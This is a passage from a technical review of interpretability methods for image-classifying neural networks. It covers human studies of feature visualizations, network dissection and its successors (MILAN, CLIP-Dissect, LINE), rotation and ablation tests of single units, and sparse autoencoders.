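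The VITAL paper also includes a study in which 58 people did three tasks. They rated how well an image of a class matched the class name, rated how well an image of an internal unit matched photographs that strongly activated it, and described an image of a class in their own words. In the two rating tasks, VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as those from competing methods. Participants' descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer in meaning to the true class name, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher.

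The design of the second task favours VITAL, because participants compared its pictures with the kind of photographs it imitates. The third task is fairer because it gives no hints, but it covers only classes. In that task, an image also scores well for looking like the class, even if the network recognizes the class by something else. If a network identified hummingbirds mainly by feeders, a faithful picture of a feeder would get a low score.

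The ratings of EnergyDPS, the diffusion-based method, have a similar limitation, because all the raters judged how clear the shared theme was and none had to predict an activation. Two AI models rated the images alongside the four people, and Zhou and colleagues report that both also gave EnergyDPS the highest scores. These studies show that newer images are easier to recognize and name, but it is still unclear whether they help people predict a unit's activation better than photographs do.

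### Finding the answer by elimination

A participant choosing between two photographs can also succeed without understanding what excites the unit. Suppose the weakly activating references all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. The participant can then correctly choose the other one by elimination, without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for two of the networks from the 2023 study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what the unit prefers. Anyone relying on those images should have scored 50%, the chance level, but people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840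 trials), both significantly above chance.

Earlier scores were therefore too high, by different amounts for different networks. The 2023 study reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is more than 26 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 now ranks higher.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 could gain about 46. Both gained roughly 57% of what was possible, which would make them equal. ResNet-50's published lead disappears whether the gains are compared in points or as a share of the possible gain.

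The flaw does not overturn the main result from 2020. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, people had no weakly activating images to use for elimination, and photographs still beat synthesized images, 73% to about 65%. The covering experiment also avoided the problem because it had no weakly activating references and had its own measured baseline of 60%.

The automated score has the same weakness. If the strong references are equally similar to both new photographs, they cancel out of the formula, leaving s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻). In the earlier example this is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, which is still enough for the program to favour the right answer. A close match with human scores doesn't rule out this shortcut, because people could use it too. Automated scoring of explanations for language models has other shortcuts, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*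 (2026) warns that they could inflate the scores.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants saw a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single units because one unit often responds to several things.

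In the first task, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap for that photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and let m be the share with a value below the average. The score is

0.5 × p / m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

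A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores close to 1. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of all pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.75.

Clicking at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.40 in this example, although the researchers treat 0.5 as chance level. The correction slightly disadvantages features that are active in one small spot, because most pixels are then below average.

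In the second task, people described the feature in a short sentence. The researchers used a model that compares images with text to score how well each description fitted the activating parts of the photographs. They call this score plausibility. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19, and the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The researchers also measured agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

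Colin and colleagues analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on large collections of unlabelled images or of images paired with text. All were about the same size except ViT-S, which was smaller.

| Network | Training | Pointing score (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
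|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on pointing and agreement. Leavitt and Morcos had described this danger of people feeling that they understand when they do not.

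The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. Networks whose features were active in small regions did better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for pointing. People can point to a definite place when a feature is concentrated, while a feature spread over half the photograph might reflect an object, its background or both. The scoring puts concentrated features at a slight disadvantage, so it can't explain this result.

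Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's ability and the interpretability of its features are unrelated, but six networks are too few to establish that. With so few, even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and accuracy at outlining objects was not statistically significant. The correlations with classification accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, similar to the one across 835 networks in 2024. A moderate trade-off between accuracy and interpretability fits both sets of results.

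The new tasks depend on other tools that have their own limitations. A heatmap only estimates where a feature is active, and the text model has its own biases. When the researchers used a second heatmap method, the scores fell but the ranking of the networks changed little. People could also get some clicks right by choosing the main object, much as they beat chance in the covering experiment without any references.

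### Ordinary activations and repairs

In the 2020 experiment, the more strongly activating photograph in each pair always came from the top 110 of 50,000 (about 0.2%). A classifier also uses the many moderate activations below that level. Accuracy fell steeply on harder pairs, which suggests that people cannot predict these activations well. Someone who scores 92% on extreme pairs may have learned to recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly without knowing how it responds to other images.

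Predicting a unit is also different from using that knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines two separate measures:

- Explanation utility is the probability that a person predicts the model correctly with the explanation, minus the probability without it.
- Debugging utility is the probability that a person fixes an error with the explanation, minus the probability without it.

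In the covering experiment, the explanation utility of synthesized images was eight percentage points (68% − 60%). None of these experiments measured debugging utility, which can't be inferred from explanation utility. People might predict a colour detector's responses perfectly and still not know why the network confuses two breeds of dog, while a rough idea of what a unit detects might be enough to reveal that a classifier depends on the background.

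According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a testable claim about debugging needs a stable part of the network to change, a prediction of what the change will do, and a clear criterion for success. The classifiers that label pictures of feeders as "hummingbird" would be a suitable case. Researchers could ask one group of people to correct the mistake using synthesized images of the relevant units, a second group using photographs, and a third using neither, then compare how often each group succeeds.

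## Labelling units with concepts: network dissection

A person has to interpret both dataset examples and synthesized images. Paid workers did this for the scene network in 2014, but repeating it for every unit of every new network is impractical. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. It compares the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people have marked with a concept, such as "dog" or "striped", and returns the best-matching concept and a score. The calculation is the same for every network, so researchers can also use the scores to compare layers, architectures and training tasks.

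### Broden

The method needs images in which people have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), and had a program assign one of 11 colour names to every pixel.

| Category | Concepts | Average number of samples per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
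| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The researchers report 1,197 concepts in total. The rows add up to more, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, while most of the others apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels. For instance, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

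### Scoring a unit

The procedure needs only forward passes through the network:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between the recorded values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's region, M.
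5. For each concept, compare M with the region that has the concept's label, L, and compute the intersection over union across the dataset: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If the score is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The sums in step 5 include only images with labels in the concept's category, so images without texture labels do not lower the score of a unit that responds to stripes.

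Suppose a unit's region has 400 pixels, the region labelled "dog" has 1,000, and they share 60. Together they cover 400 + 1,000 − 60 = 1,340 pixels, so the IoU is 60/1,340, or about 0.045. The unit counts as a dog detector, although only 15% of its region lies on dogs and that region covers only 6% of the dog pixels.

The match is still much better than chance. If the unit's 400 pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 80,000 pixels, and dogs cover 1.25% of them. A region of 400 pixels placed at random would share about five pixels with the dogs, a twelfth of the actual overlap. A score just above 0.04 can therefore reflect a real association, but it isn't enough to call the unit a "detector" in the everyday sense.

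The fixed size of the unit's region also caps the score. Even if all 400 pixels lay on dogs, the IoU would be only 400/1,000, or 0.4. Every pixel is assigned one of 11 colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of pixels, and a perfect detector for it would score at most 0.5/9, or about 0.055. A low score therefore means something different for a widespread concept than for a rare one.

### What the labels showed

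Bau and colleagues summarized each layer by counting how many different concepts had at least one detector. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Training on Places produced more detectors for high-level concepts than training on ImageNet, consistent with the researchers' 2014 findings.

In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, placed the newer DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. The researchers acknowledge that the count favours layers with many units, and VGG came first when they divided the count by the number of units. InceptionV1 ranked highest in a much later automated test by Zimmermann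 and colleagues, which measured how easily examples predict a unit's response rather than how much of a word list a layer covers.

The researchers also examined self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as reassembling a scrambled picture. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One network, trained to colour greyscale photographs, had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Another, trained to predict the sounds that accompany a picture, had some object detectors, perhaps because recognizing people and cars helps with that task. The researchers suggested that units learn to represent whatever the task requires.

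Zhou and colleagues followed this process in an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then on Places. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. Two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, and a unit for white dogs became one for waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed, all but eight had a new concept that resembled the old one, most often in shape or texture.

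Networks with more detectors were not always more accurate. Batch normalization, a rescaling step that speeds up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet but raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%. Random mixtures of a layer's units also matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves, although a network can classify equally well from either.

### Checking the labels with people

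To test the labels, the researchers showed paid workers 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a word or phrase described most of the regions. Some labels came from network dissection and others from people, and the workers did not know which were which. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet trained on Places, the workers accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the human ones. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

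Label quality depended on the type of concept. In the last layer, workers accepted 75% of the dissection labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of those texture units. Some mismatches may be differences in emphasis. For example, people called one unit a window detector, while the program labelled it "chequered".

The test covered only the 194 of 256 units in the last layer that people had already managed to describe, so it did not assess labels for the other 62. As in 2014, the workers also saw only each unit's strongest responses.

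### Threshold and vocabulary

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that the original paper does not explain why its threshold is as low as 0.04. Even the paper's best examples score only about 0.3, and up to 37 ResNet units share the label "airplane". Bau and colleagues reported that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That supports their comparisons between networks, but not the claim that a particular unit with a score of 0.045 detects dogs.

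The activation threshold in step 2 has a larger effect on individual labels. Zhou and colleagues describe one unit that matched paintings and another that matched horses at the usual 0.5% threshold. When they loosened the threshold to include weaker activations, the best label for both was the colour brown. They prefer the strict threshold because it reveals finer distinctions between units, but the label "horse" then describes only that unit's strongest activations.

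The fixed vocabulary also causes errors. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit for the corner of a room gets no suitable label because Broden has no such concept, and that a unit for the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count. A unit without a label may therefore have a clear function that the word list doesn't cover. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) still use the method in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* as a "best-effort approach" to labelling directions, but they note that the limited annotations may bias the results.

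### A segmentation network replaces the hand labels

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced hand-labelled images with a segmentation network, which outlines and names the things in a picture. This let them dissect a network on any collection of images. They raised the share of positions above the activation threshold from 0.5% to 1%. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

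One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the training labels were for scenes such as "hangar" and "runway" and did not include "airplane" itself. The researchers tested the unit on ImageNet images, which were not used to train the network. Using only a cutoff on the unit's highest activation, they separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A unit can therefore be a useful detector despite a low IoU. For example, a unit that responds mainly to the tail can detect an airplane while covering little of its outline.

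This result weakens the objection to low scores. So does the segmentation network's own average IoU for objects, which was only 23.4% even though it was trained to outline them. However, the network's mistakes now affect the labels too, and the vocabulary is still limited to what the network has learned to recognize.

### Adding and removing trees and doors

Overlap alone cannot show that a unit plays a role in how a network handles a concept. Bau and colleagues tested for such a role directly in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to turn random numbers into pictures that another cannot distinguish from photographs. The training photographs had no object labels.

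The researchers ran the segmentation network on the generated pictures and compared its outlines with each unit's activity. A "tree" unit in a generator is active before the picture exists, so it may help to produce trees but cannot detect them.

In a generator trained on photographs of churches, researchers took a layer of 512 units and set the 20 that best matched trees to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The researchers also forced 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions. This added doors to buildings, most easily where there was already a window. The size and style of each door suited its surroundings. The same change almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

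These experiments are stronger evidence than an IoU score because changing the units had the effects their labels implied. They also show that the labels are incomplete. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must contribute to trees. The door units could not produce a door without suitable surroundings, so later layers must combine these units' activity with information about the rest of the scene.

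### Descriptions in free language

To get beyond a fixed word list, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a system called MILAN to write phrases. They first asked people to describe what the 15 most strongly activating images of a unit had in common, with the active regions highlighted. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. For a new unit with example images E, MILAN looks for the description d that maximizes

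log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe these images with d. The second raises the score of descriptions that people rarely use for other units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these images and 0.1 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.15 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, the scores are about −1.15 and −0.52, so the more specific phrase scores higher, even though people would use it less often for these images.

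On four networks left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions agreed with people's more closely than network dissection's labels did. On AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for instance, MILAN's agreement score was 0.38 and network dissection's was 0.24. MILAN's errors included "noodle dishes" for a unit that people had linked to yellow and green animals, food and instruments.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the descriptions to repair a classifier. They trained it on photographs from ten classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the photographs, and tested it on photographs with random class names. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units they examined as responding to text. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units without regard to their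 descriptions raised it by less than one point. They chose the number 13 using the misleading test images, and when they chose the number of units without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without collecting human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph in a collection. It then chooses the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took about four minutes, compared with more than four hours for network dissection.

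The researchers tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose correct labels are the class names. In a network trained on scenes, it gave exactly the right label to 58% of the 267 output units whose names appear in Broden, compared with 44% for network dissection. Hidden units have no official names, so the researchers judged a random sample of 500 descriptions and considered 65.5% a good match.

CLIP-Dissect can label units with things that do not appear in its photographs. Using a collection with no dogs, it correctly labelled 46 of 118 output units for dog breeds. However, it does not use the location of a unit's activity, which makes simple local patterns harder to identify. The best version uses only the 100 photographs that activate a unit most, so it relies on the strongest activations as much as network dissection does.

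### Testing a description on new images

A simple way to check a description is to see whether it fits examples that the system did not use to write it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes a pipeline in which a model writes a sentence from up to five of a feature's strongest examples, then judges which new samples fit it. Some of these samples activate the feature and others are random. Random samples make the test fairly easy. If few of them contain animals, "animals" could pass as a description of a unit that responds only to dogs.

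Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, instead use an image generator to create images from the description. They then measure how often these images activate the unit above the level that only 1% of ordinary photographs reach. For one unit, 98% of the images of a "curly dense coat" exceeded that level, compared with only 26% of the images of "small round beards", although both descriptions came from photographs that strongly activated the unit.

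| Method | Average share of generated images that passed |
|---|---|
| Network dissection | 45% |
| MILAN | 46% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 55–58% |
| Ji and colleagues | 86% |

These figures are for the layer before the output of a ResNet-50. All the methods did far better than the 1% expected from random photographs. Ji and colleagues lead partly because they kept only units with a sharp preference and discarded descriptions with below-average results. Without that last step, their score was 73%.

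The test can expose a wrong description but not one that is too narrow. If a unit responds to any curly fur, pictures of poodles will activate it, and "poodle" will pass. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by trying many descriptions. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another concept. One unit's initial labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended with "weightlifting". On average, the language model proposed the winning label for 25% of units, so the starting list of 1,000 ImageNet classes had missed a better description for at least that many.

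LINE did best on CoSy, a benchmark by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024). CoSy compares a unit's response to images generated from a description with its response to other images. LINE also searches with generated images, so this test favours it, and CoSy's measures fail some sanity checks that other researchers published in 2025. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added other kinds of tests. In one, they used an image editor to remove the described object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. In other cases, the editor left the object in place or introduced artifacts, so a failed test did not necessarily mean the label was wrong.

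Another test covered the full range of activations. For each unit, the researchers measured the correlation between its activations on a whole dataset and a separate model's ratings of how well each image matched the unit's label. LINE had the highest average, but it was only about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. The researchers conclude that LINE's labels fit the whole range of activations, not just the highest ones, but such a small correlation is weak support for that. The correlation may be low partly because most images contain nothing related to a given label and the ratings are imperfect. Even so, LINE's labels accounted for very little of how a unit's activation varied across images.

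## Testing whether single units are the right thing to study

Network dissection labels one unit at a time, and most synthesized images also show what a single unit responds to. The same methods would work for any direction, meaning a weighted combination of a layer's units. If the units have activations a₁, a₂, … at one position, a direction with weights v₁, v₂, … has the activation v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … at that position. A single unit is the direction with one weight equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. Researchers can rank photographs by a direction's activation or synthesize an image that maximizes it.

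Studying single units makes the most sense if people find them more meaningful than other directions in activation space and if the network depends on the units that people can interpret, but one could be true without the other.

### Random directions

In the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also questioned whether single units are special. They compared the images that most strongly activated single units in a digit network and in AlexNet with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layers. In both cases, the images in each set seemed to share a theme. The researchers concluded that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations".

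This is weak evidence because they judged the images by eye, and people are good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures. A random direction's top images may also have something in common because they all excite many of the same units, and photographs that do so tend to look alike.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used network dissection to count matches with concepts rather than rely on this impression. A random set of directions should match about as many concepts as the units do if concepts lie along most directions, but far fewer if training lines concepts up with individual units.

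Researchers applied a random rotation to the 256-unit last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. This replaces the 256 activations at each position with 256 mixtures of them, without changing the lengths of activation vectors or the angles between them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when the researchers rotated the layer only part of the way.

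The rotated layer contains exactly the same information, because a rotation can be undone. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, and let g be the rest of the network, so the output is g(f(x)). Let Q be the rotation and Qᵀ its reverse. A new network can compute Qf(x), rotate it back, and continue as before:

g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)).

Suppose a layer has a dog unit with an activation of 3 and a wheel unit with an activation of 1. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83. Reversing the rotation before the next layer restores 3 and 1, so the network's output stays the same. But the first new number measures dogs minus wheels, and the second dogs plus wheels. With 256 units the mixing is much more thorough, since each unit typically has a weight of about 1/16 in each mixture.

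A layer can therefore be just as useful for classification without interpretable units, so it is puzzling that training produces them. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, note that researchers usually attribute them to functions such as the ReLU, which act on each unit separately. If the wheel unit's value before the ReLU is −1, the ReLU sets it to zero. In the rotated version the two values are 2.83 and 1.41, both positive, so a ReLU would change neither. The network can switch off single units but not arbitrary mixtures of them, which favors learning separate things in separate units.

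In the extended version of the dissection study, Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for a concept with the best direction from a random rotation. The unit matched better for most concepts. Rotation made a second network less interpretable too.

These results show that units outperform random directions, which are a weak baseline. Carefully chosen directions might still outperform units.

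In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that, in their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. This fits both earlier results, since Szegedy and colleagues showed that random directions can look meaningful and Bau and colleagues measured how often they match a concept. The essay includes clear images for several random directions, but Olah and colleagues state that they picked these directions by hand.

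They also added a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics, and when they maximized the sum, they got a black-and-white mosaic. Some combinations of units are evidently meaningful, but the researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

### Units that respond to unrelated things

The same essay describes a unit that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars (unit 55 of mixed4e, a layer in the middle of InceptionV1). Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Its images do not all belong to one category, unlike those of the unit for several kinds of ball. A single image or label would describe unit 55 poorly. For example, the network dissection label "cat" would leave out the cars.

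Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar in 2016, in the fully connected layers of a network like AlexNet. For one neuron, the search produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever it started. Other neurons in these layers gave a single coherent image, such as an arch. The researchers said the results showed how little anyone knew about what these neurons do.

Polysemantic units weaken the case for studying single units, but interpretable units could still be important. Researchers used ablation to test whether a network depends on them.

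### Removing units one at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class. Their selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 for its favourite class and 1 for the rest scores 3/5, or 0.6. The index is 0 if all classes excite the unit equally and 1 if only one class excites it.

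They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should do the most harm. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, though the correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

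Batch normalization also made units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network and warned that activation maximization and other methods that focus on such units may mislead.

However, a unit can respond to one clear thing without being highly selective for one class. Suppose a unit detects eyes, and its activation averages 4 for each of ImageNet's 398 animal classes and 0 for the other 602. Its average over all classes except its favourite is about 1.59, so its selectivity index is (4 − 1.59)/(4 + 1.59) ≈ 0.43. A unit that responds only to a single breed of dog would score 1, although the eye detector is just as easy to understand and probably more useful. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to it.

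Averaging accuracy over all classes can also hide the harm from removing a unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

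Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the drop in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but a good predictor of the drop in the worst-affected class.

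Which class is worst affected depends partly on chance, because the researchers picked the largest of 365 changes and tested each class on only 200 photographs. But in the published examples, the damaged classes closely matched what the unit detects, which chance would not explain.

### Four units and a ski resort

A few years later, Bau and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test on the VGG-16 scene classifier from their 2020 dissection study. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to recognize a class in the training photographs. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on other photographs, so that chance in the ranking could not make a unit look important.

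The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes (guessing gives 50%) and how often it chose the correct scene from 365 options.

| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
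| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network lost nearly all its ability to recognize ski resorts without those 20 units, but kept most of it when they were the only units left in the layer. The pattern held for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

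The units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many classes. This helps reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Snow or trees can be evidence for many different scenes, so a unit that detects them may have a low class selectivity index yet be important and easy to interpret.

This is strong evidence that the network uses units people can interpret. It doesn't show that units are the best way to divide up the layer, because the researchers removed only units. Removing 20 well-chosen directions might have done as much damage or more.

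### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop such units, because it removes a unit only after the network has learned to work with it. If several units do the same job, removing one may have little effect even when the job is essential.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss:

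loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selective units, and a positive α rewards them. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when the researchers cut its selectivity by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α they tried.

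A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selectivity into mixtures of units, much as Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective direction. The selectivity of these directions also fell as the penalty grew, so it had not merely moved from single units into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed nearly the same at every setting. These layers are close to the output, which has to separate the classes.

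The experiment shows that an image classifier can work with little class selectivity in its units, but not that an ordinary network doesn't use the selective units it has learned. The ski-resort results suggest that it does use them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that class selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training images, even if the finished network can work without it.

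There is also evidence that other kinds of selectivity matter more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita's finding that removing units with a strong preference for edges at one angle did more harm than removing units with a weak preference. They later called class selectivity in single neurons a possible "red herring" for understanding networks. This criticism applies more clearly to selectivity for classes than for features such as edges or snow.

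### From polysemantic units to sparse autoencoders

If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the network must still be able to tell them apart. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes the usual explanation, that the network spreads each feature over several units. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer also represents more features than it has units.

Suppose a layer has four units and represents six things, each by switching on a different pair of units. Cats switch on units 1 and 2, cars switch on units 1 and 3, and lamps switch on units 1 and 4, so unit 1 is polysemantic. A unit in the next layer can still detect cats by adding the first two activations, subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU. This gives 1 for a cat (1 + 1 − 1) and 0 for a car or a lamp (1 + 0 − 1). The direction with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0 describes cats better than any single unit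 does.

The arrangement works only if few things appear together. If birds switch on units 2 and 4, a bird next to a car switches on all four units, and the next layer wrongly detects a cat.

Researchers can look for such directions by factorization. They put the activations from many images into a table, with one row for each position and one column for each unit, and approximate it as the product of two smaller tables. One lists the directions, and the other records how much of each direction every position contains. Non-negative matrix factorization allows only positive numbers and zeros in both tables, so directions can add together but not cancel.

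A sparse autoencoder can find many more directions than the layer has units. It first turns the layer's activations e into a longer list z, and then tries to rebuild e from it:

z = ReLU(W₁(e − b) + c), and ê = W₂z + b.

W₁, W₂, b and c are numbers that it learns, and each column of W₂ is one direction in the dictionary. In the simplest version, training minimizes

‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ|z_k|.

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalizes using many items at once, so most entries of z are zero for any given image. In the four-unit example, describing a cat takes two items if the dictionary contains single units but only one if it contains the direction for cats, so the penalty favours that direction.

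Some versions limit the number of active directions instead of applying a penalty. In their 2026 study of how well people understand vision transformers, Colin and colleagues used dictionaries of 7,680 directions for the larger networks and kept only the 38 strongest for each image patch. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to image encoders, diffusion models and models that process both images and text.

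Training never refers to human concepts, so people may not understand the directions. Researchers have to measure whether the directions are clearer than single units.

### Comparing the new directions with units

Klindt and colleagues compared several methods for finding directions in the activations of an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each direction by using a computer model of visual similarity to measure how alike its five most strongly activating images were. The best directions came from K-means, which sorts the activations into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder.

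Klindt and colleagues also had the model choose between two images, as people had done in earlier experiments. It made better predictions for the K-means directions than for the units, on both easy and hard pairs. This advantage was largest when the model compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by the kind of object. The researchers chose an early layer because their measure agreed best with people's choices there, so the result provides little evidence about the late layers, where units that respond to objects appear.

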